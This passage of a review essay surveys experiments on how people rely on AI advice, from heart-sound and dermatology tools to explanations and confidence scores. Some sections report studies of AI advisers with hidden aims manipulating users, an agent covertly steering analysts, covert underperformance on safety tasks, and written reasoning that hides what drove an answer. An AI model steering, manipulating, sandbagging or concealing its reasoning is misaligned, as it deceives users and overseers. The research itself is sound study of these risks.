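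The people who saw the longer video knew more about the tool, but their letters contained more language errors per word, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups asked for and edited suggestions about equally often, and raters found no difference in the relevance, flow or tone of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool better may have made people trust it too much.

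This is weak evidence that understanding does harm. In a pilot with eight people, those who saw the longer video accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions, the opposite of the main result. In the main experiment, 16 of the 24 people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the longer one. The count of errors in the letters also included mistakes that people made themselves. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that native language explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but an experiment this small could easily miss such an effect. The longer video may also have tired people.

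The effect, if real, concerns knowledge of how the tool works, not of its error boundary. The longer video didn't help participants tell which suggestions were faulty. The tool chose the faulty ones at random, so participants could find them only by reading each suggestion carefully. All the participants noticed that the tool made mistakes. The experiment therefore suggests that explaining how a system works may not help people who could catch its errors by reading.

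In the experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, about 200 people classified samples with the help of a biased AI, and researchers warned some of them that the AI could be wrong. Of those warned, 93 percent later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. People in both groups who had noticed errors gave similar estimates of how common they were, at 24.4 and 20.5 percent. The paper reports that the warning also made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias themselves. This is evidence that telling people a system is fallible can change how it affects them, but a general warning doesn't show them which cases to check.

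People may respond differently to a recommendation just because they think it comes from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was labelled as a person's or an AI's, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. They then measured how far the experts' revised scores were from a fair score. According to Silicon Canals, the experts were 1,339 working teachers in Greece. In one example, ticks on the page showed that the work deserved eight points, but the score was five.

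Teachers were more likely to accept a score that was too harsh if they believed that an AI had given it, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Opacity can't fully explain this overreliance, because the teachers had everything they needed to correct the score. The AI label gave them no information about how the AI graded or where it tended to fail, so the experiment doesn't test whether such knowledge would have helped. The teachers' reliance also didn't match their stated distrust of AI, which would suggest that they'd correct its scores more often than a colleague's.

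## Experiments with faults and preferences hidden from the operator

The teachers who accepted a harsh score could have corrected it by counting the ticks on the page, but operators often have no such check. Several recent experiments deliberately put people in that position by planting a fault in a system, or giving it a preference for one answer over another, without telling them. A fault makes the output wrong, but a preference may produce output with no mistakes, because it biases the choice between options that a competent person could defend.

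### A heart-sound system that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended an answer for each of 40 recordings. The researchers had edited these recommendations so that the AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. They told participants only that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

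Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which provided a measure of unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly from block to block, and in the last three blocks it was higher than accuracy with the AI's help. Participants would have done better to follow the AI every time in the first block and ignore it in the other three, so the pairs showed no synergy in any block.

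Few of them realised this. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5 percent) reported that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5 percent) did so when the researchers asked explicitly about changes. Average agreement with "I trust the system" fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

One reason may be that participants could not easily tell when the AI's accuracy was falling. They did not learn the right answer after each recording, so the main sign of a fault was that the AI disagreed with them. The last column of the table shows how often a physician should expect to disagree with the AI if she judges 75 percent of heart sounds correctly on her own and her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

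| Recordings | AI's correct answers | Healthy hearts flagged | Abnormal hearts missed | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 11 to 20 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 21 to 30 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 31 to 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

A rise from three disagreements in ten to four or five could easily be chance, as the earlier arithmetic on detecting change suggests. She is more likely to notice a rise to seven or eight, but she still can't tell from it which of the two has gone wrong.

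What participants had been told about the system misled them about who was likely to be wrong when they disagreed with it, so a physician who reasoned correctly from that information could still do badly. If she believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time, she should conclude that it is right in about 89 percent of their disagreements, and change her answer. At the AI's true accuracy in the first block, it is right in 75 percent of disagreements, so she should still change her answer. In the second block the figure drops to 33 percent, and she should keep her own answer. In the last block the AI is always wrong, and because the question is yes-or-no, she can get the right answer by doing the opposite of what it recommends.

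The participants' ratings fit this account. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell over the experiment, and sooner than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to question their own judgement rather than the system, but they call this reading tentative and say it needs further tests.

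Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and the researchers had expected it to help. In the last block, physicians who answered first had a final score of 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so physicians who disagreed with it were always right, but some still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. The result is weak evidence that forcing does harm, because scores varied so much within each group of 24 that the gap could be due to chance. It is better evidence that forcing does not reliably protect against a fault like this one. Earlier tests of cognitive forcing had been more encouraging. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), a randomised experiment with trainee teachers,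 also found the benefit stated in its title.

The blocks always came in the same order, so anything else that changed over the session could have affected the results. Tiredness is one possibility, though it would probably have lowered unaided accuracy too. Participants also saw a visual trace of each heart sound, and in the last block only, the trace came from a different recording than the sound. The researchers meant this as an extra warning that something was broken, but as a result nobody can say how much of the final drop came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatch. Real faults are also likely to be subtler than a fall to zero within 40 cases. Physicians at work have less time and more distractions than these participants had, but they also have the patient in front of them.

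In three of the four blocks in this experiment, people did worse with the AI than without it, which is a shortfall even by the easier standard. The experiment doesn't test whether ignorance caused the shortfall, because everyone received the same misleading information about the system. Telling half of the participants after each block how accurate the AI had been would have tested that.

### Wrong labels and visible outcomes

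Physicians might have done better if they had learned what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians that information in two online experiments. The physicians treated imaginary patients with a made-up disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

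The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating, taken as the difference between the two recovery rates, was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

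| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels affected both what physicians did and what they came to believe. In the second experiment, physicians wrongly believed both that the drug worked and that it worked better for one group.

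Outcome feedback failed here partly because the physicians' own decisions shaped what they saw. At the rates in the table, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment would have recovered, compared with 48 percent of the others, simply because more of them got the drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries under each label would have seen results that seemed to confirm the AI's classification. To discover the error, she had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients. But she had left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug.

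In the first experiment, physicians left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them more to compare, and they rated the drug at 51 for that group, almost exactly right. The second experiment suggests this accuracy was a coincidence. Physicians left about 19 such patients untreated, but their average rating was still 47 when it should have been 0. People may simply give a rating near 50 when they are unsure. Many physicians also seem to have credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. In the second experiment, those who gave the drug more often rated it as more effective, for both labels.

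The wrong labels led to fewer recoveries even in the first experiment, where the drug worked. If a physician had given it to all 60 patients, 42 would have recovered on average. At the rates in the table, about 34 did. Some of that difference may come from physicians withholding the drug to see what would happen, which is sensible with an unproven treatment. However, that alone wouldn't explain why they withheld it so much more often from one group.

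In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked physicians how reliable they thought the classification had been, and measured their attitudes to AI in general. Neither was significantly related to how often the physicians gave the drug, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified those whom the labels had misled.

The physicians may also have been behaving reasonably. They knew nothing about the disease, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, but point out that at least the effectiveness ratings should have followed the evidence. They also think physicians would have given the recoveries more weight if told that the classification system was experimental. Neither experiment tested this, though doing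 so would directly test whether knowing less about a system makes people learn less from its failures. Both experiments also lacked a group of physicians who saw no labels, so the results don't show how much better people would have done without them.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from an AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered and scored 85 percent. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases, and scored 73 percent.

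Since both groups had an AI, the gap combines the effects of losing good advice on three cases and receiving bad advice instead. Measuring the harm from the bad advice alone would require a comparison with physicians who had no AI.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also stop looking for the right one. If so, the trial shows that bad advice makes diagnosis worse, and the result shouldn't be called automation bias.

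Researchers could settle this with a control group of physicians who get the same errors in the same words, but attributed to a colleague or a reference book. If those errors did as much damage as the AI's, the objection would be right. Goulas and colleagues used this kind of control with their Greek teachers, and the source made a difference when the scores were too harsh. But in an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public treated the same kind of imaginary patients using labels that the researchers did not describe as coming from an AI, and the labels misled them too. Both findings can be true if wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and attributing it to an AI sometimes adds to the effect.

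The objection concerns automation more than opacity. A physician can't inspect a colleague's mind either, and she may know as little about when her colleague gets things wrong as about when the AI does. If errors from both mislead her equally, the reason could still be that she doesn't know when either source fails. Testing this would require another group of physicians, who receive the AI's wrong advice along with an accurate description of the kinds of cases in which it fails. If they did better than the physicians who received the AI's wrong advice without that description, ignorance would be at least part of the cause.

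*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) compared people who had AI advice with people who had none. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and could always decline to answer. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They answered more questions than people without it, but were right only about a third as often and were nearly twice as confident. It made little difference whether they had asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the AI less and decline more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

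This shows that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. It can't show how access to the AI affects people overall, because the researchers had removed the questions where the AI would have helped. It also doesn't answer Zwaan and colleagues, since nobody received the same wrong answers from a person. But it identifies a harm that accuracy scores can hide. The physicians who classified heart sounds had to choose between normal and abnormal. In a clinic they could have said they weren't sure and ordered an ultrasound, and an AI that always offers an answer may make them less likely to do so.

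### An agent with a preference

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied choices that involved no identifiable error, unlike the experiments so far, in which someone who knew the truth could have pointed one out. They recruited 50 people who analyse cause and effect in data for a living. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running programs, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised the service, and farms could choose whether to join. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

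*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions they had to make, each with two defensible options. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' productivity levels, adjusting for known differences between them, or compare how much each group had improved. They could estimate the effect for all the cooperative's members or only for the farms that had enrolled, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. These choices can change the result. For example, if farms that took the advice grew more by spending heavily on fertiliser, the service will look better per hectare than per dollar.

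For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify anything, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned an option to favour.

The analysts chose the option that a coin toss had assigned the agent to favour 86 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a position switched 60 percent of the time when the agent then argued for the other side, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them.

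For 77 percent of the decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. For 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this to anchoring among people, where the first number or proposal in a discussion tends to pull later ones towards it.

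When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 percent of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. There is limited evidence that they were deceiving themselves. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and someone convinced by an argument will normally give the argument as her reason, not where she first heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would not have learned how far the agent had shaped the analysis.

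The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one final recommendation, so the experiment was less able to detect an effect on the recommendation. The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the earlier decisions affected the estimate it was based on. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

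The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives an interesting result, and registering late weakens that protection. Such a choice is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, but the exploratory result deserves more caution because it wasn't part of the plan. The analysts also knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years of experience or less. People who know a field well may have firmer opinions about how to measure things in it.

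Analyses done with the agent were better in the respects that someone could check. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But the people in the comparison group chose to work without AI, and they may differ from the others in skill or in how seriously they took the task. These figures are therefore consistent with a large benefit but don't establish one.

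A manager could reasonably accept this trade-off. If both options are defensible, the choice between them may matter little, while a sharp fall in serious flaws would matter a great deal. But organisations often ask for several analyses to get independent opinions. Suppose that, without the agent, analysts would split evenly on each of the four decisions. Two of them would then make the same four choices about one time in 16. If both used an agent with the same preferences and followed it 86 percent of the time, they would do so about one time in three. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although much of it would come from the agent.

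### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in that study favored one side but had nothing to gain if the analyst did badly. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advisers an aim that conflicted with the user's interests. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Its 233 participants each considered three imaginary situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or personal problems such as a fight with a close friend. For every situation, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser, and rated them again.

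One group had a neutral adviser. A second had an adviser with hidden instructions to promote one of the worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes these instructions as a scoring system that awarded 100 points if the user ended up preferring the target option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best. A third group's adviser had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

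With personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases after talking to either manipulative adviser, compared with 13 percent after talking to the neutral one. With purchases, they switched to the best option in about 5 percent of cases after talking to a manipulative adviser, compared with 32 percent after talking to the neutral one. The list of tactics added little to the effect of the hidden aim, which changed people's choices even though the adviser had no special training in how to pursue it.

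Most people didn't notice the manipulation, and between 76 and 87 percent of those with a manipulative adviser called it helpful. The researchers did not ask whether anyone suspected an ulterior motive, but some people mentioned one unprompted. In the purchasing decisions, 13 percent of those with the simpler manipulative adviser did so, compared with 29 percent of those whose adviser used tactics. Nobody with the neutral adviser did. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation slightly easier to detect without making it more effective.

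Ratings from before and after the conversation show that many people ended up with worse preferences than they'd had on their own. That is a failure of augmentation, although the choices were hypothetical. Each adviser had a profile of the user's personality and at least ten turns of conversation in which to use it, which is more than many real advisers have. As with the analysts, none of the participants knew about the hidden aim, so the study can't show how much a warning would have protected them.

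### Why a preference is harder to check than a fault

In both studies the researchers planted the preferences, so the results can't show how often real ones occur in commercial agents, which don't normally receive secret instructions to favour one statistical method. But hidden preferences can arise without anyone planting them. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent on the farming task without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. In November 2026, OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that how much of a task one of its models completed varied with how the task was framed.

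In principle, people can detect a fault by comparing a system's output with the correct answers. The heart sounds had verified diagnoses, and anyone who checked the AI's recommendations against them would have found the decline at once. The physicians couldn't make this comparison, but a hospital or manufacturer with later test results could. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these institutions are better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions.

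No such comparison exists for the analysts' choices. If yield per hectare and yield per dollar are both defensible, there is no correct answer to check the choice against, and more data or time won't produce one. Even if the cooperative extended the service and productivity rose by 5 percent, that wouldn't show which measure the analyst should have used. A reviewer who looks for mistakes will find none. The definitions of overreliance and underreliance don't apply either, because both depend on whether the system was right.

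The advisers in the study by Sabour and colleagues fall between these cases. They had a hidden preference, but the researchers designed the situations so that one option was best. One bad purchase was a product that didn't exist, which a user could have discovered with a quick search. Another tied the buyer to a subscription. Whether a user can catch a hidden preference thus depends on whether she can verify how the options differ, not on how the preference got there.

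Even when every option is defensible, an operator can find out whether an agent has a preference and whether it matters. Asking the same agent again is a poor test, because an agent that makes the same choices in 91 percent of runs will usually repeat them, and the agreement may reassure the analyst. A different model might choose differently, unless its developers trained it on similar material. The analyst could also test how much the result depends on the choices. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent that writes code quickly can run them all. If the service clears the board's threshold in all 16, the agent's preferences don't matter. If it does so in only nine, the board should know that before it decides. Turner thinks an analyst should be able to explain how the conclusions would change before signing the report.

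This would not tell the board which of the 16 analyses to believe. Someone still has to decide whether the cooperative cares more about output or cost, and the agent's training gives it no special authority to decide that. The analysts were there partly to make such decisions, but most of the time they took the agent's side, which had been chosen by a coin flip.

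## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and other remedies

If people use AI systems badly because they know too little about them, telling them more should help. Researchers have tried explaining a system's outputs, showing how confident it is, having people answer before they see the system's answer, and teaching them where it fails. Experiments on most of these remedies also test whether ignorance causes the poor use. But a failed remedy is hard to interpret, because ignorance may not have been the problem, or the remedy may not have supplied the knowledge people lacked.

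Explanations are a popular remedy for opacity. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. But half of them trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

### Showing people the whole model

The most direct remedy for opacity is to show people exactly how a system works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using a formula that predicted the prices of New York apartments. The simpler of two versions added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment. Some participants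 saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, people with a model's help were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model alone, so they would have done better to copy it. Those who saw the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs.

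The formula also made some large mistakes. Neither version accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers distracted people from what was odd about the apartment. In a third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, half saw a message in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the model more, and also seeing the formula made no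 significant difference among them.

The formula contained the information people needed. The researchers used it to design apartments that it would misprice. For example, it adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it overprices a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. But the researchers had time to work this out, while participants had only a dozen or fewer apartments to price. A sentence about the relevant feature helped participants when the whole formula did not. Participants were also members of the public, and an engineer looking for faults in a system would have more reason and more time to study how it works.

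### Explanations as arguments

Showing a radiologist every calculation in a neural network would not be useful, so most explanations cover one output at a time. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that in eight earlier studies of people working with an AI whose outputs came with explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. This weakens the evidence for explanations, because anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood it better.

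Bansal and colleagues used reviews and logic questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that they could separate understanding from persuasion. Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed this experiment. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for a review or a short argument for the answer to a logic question.

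On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Together they were right 89 percent of the time when the AI showed only its confidence score, and 88 percent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written or selected them.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help people when the AI was right and harm them when it was wrong. This happened on the logic questions because the researchers had prepared a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and equally concise. Such an argument gave people a reason to accept the AI's answer but no information about whether it was wrong.

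The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

### A dermatology tool with four kinds of output

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

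Each member of the public looked at 12 photos and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photos. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also saw one extra feature each, which was a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or an explanation in words from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's unaided answers.

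| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Explanations in words did better overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the same gains and losses held for a less accurate AI, people would do better with the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 percent. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, but a wrong prediction hurt people significantly more when it came with an explanation in words than when it came alone.

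In one case, the AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist can judge whether this mole is asymmetrical enough to matter, but most patients can't.

The AI's help raised the public's accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, but copying the AI would have achieved 83.3 percent, so this was augmentation without synergy. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so they could also test whether explanations reduced the shortfall. Any reduction came from people following the AI more, rather than from recognising its mistakes.

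The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in photos of many different skin conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without the AI and about 33 percent with it. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Columbia DBMI calls expertise a firewall, but physicians who were so rarely right on their own had few correct answers that bad advice could change. They also followed good advice too little, since copying the AI would have made them right about 79 percent of the time. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people, because on the same task students were more likely than physicians to be right only when the AI was.

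Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with a bare prediction. They gained about 8 points less with explanations in words, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). One clear benefit of the explanations was that physicians' confidence in their diagnoses matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

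Other experiments with doctors also have mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9 percent with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent when explanations were added, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

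### What stated reasoning leaves out

In Xu and colleagues' study, one AI model classified the moles, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote explanations for the classifier's predictions. These explanations gave reasons why a prediction might be right, but they couldn't show people how the classifier had reached it.

The reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers can omit what influenced the answer, even though the same model produces both. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a study in which the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned an inserted answer only about 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another test, researchers gave a model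 a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. They analysed its internal processing and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4.

Reasoning models differ greatly in how often they acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The average was 69.7 percent by one scoring method and 82.6 percent by another, so the result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint.

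Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show them only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8 percent, it didn't acknowledge the hint in either. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of these cases.

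Reasoning can also mislead without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Its own tests also found reasoning that contained no false statements but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

Larger models seem to explain their own decisions better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. But one prompting method produced edits that were more like a person's and less faithful to what the model relied on, so a more convincing explanation can be less accurate.

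*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. If so, operators have better grounds for trusting the steps of a long calculation than a stated reason for choosing between two defensible options. The analysts who evaluated the farming service got their reasons for such a choice from an agent with hidden instructions to favour one side.

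### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can be useful if it helps people check the answer, even if it doesn't describe how the system works. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some people, the screen also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake without knowing how the AI worked.

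The first study had 340 participants. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones, which were 50 squares across, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check the path, but in a large maze, checking is much less work than solving.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. They described the same path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, 114 people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

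Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice: people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain. They think explanations often failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. To check an AI's explanation for a logic question, for example, people still have to read the question and think it through.

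Since the researchers varied whether people saw the path, the experiment shows that seeing it reduced overreliance. It's weaker evidence that ignorance of the system had caused the overreliance, because the path let people check the AI's answers without learning which mazes it tended to get wrong. Many real tasks don't allow such an easy check. A heat map, for example, doesn't let a patient confirm that a mole is cancerous.

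### Confidence scores

Confidence scores come closer to giving operators the knowledge they need, because a good score separates the cases a system handles well from those it may get wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews with the highest confidence scores and on 18 of the other 25. If people had followed the AI on the first 25 and judged the rest themselves, with the 82 percent accuracy they had on beer reviews in general, they would have got 89 percent right overall. People who were shown the score also got 89 percent right.

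The match may be a coincidence, since reviews that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people. But it suggests that explanations added so little partly because the score had already given people a rough idea of the error boundary. The experiment can't show how much the score helped, because everyone who had the AI's advice also saw its confidence.

Chatbot users usually don't get a confidence score and have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the probabilities that language models assigned to their answers with users' estimates of whether those answers were right. After reading the models' standard explanations, users overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded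 the explanations to reflect the models' own probabilities, users' estimates improved, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This is good evidence that people misjudge models partly because they don't see how uncertain the models are. The experiments varied what people learned about the reliability of each answer, but they measured people's beliefs, not how well people and models performed together.

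Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, plan to measure how well people who monitor shipping perform with an AI system that estimates how reliable its own advice is in each situation. In the first phase, 35 people worked without AI and correctly classified about 81 percent of vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Their mistakes tended towards the less threatening category. They recognised at least 95 percent of friendly vessels in every scenario, but only 60 percent of suspect vessels in one scenario. These baseline results don't show whether reliability estimates help, but they suggest that the estimates will be most valuable if they are accurate for suspect vessels, where people have the most to gain from good advice.

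### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

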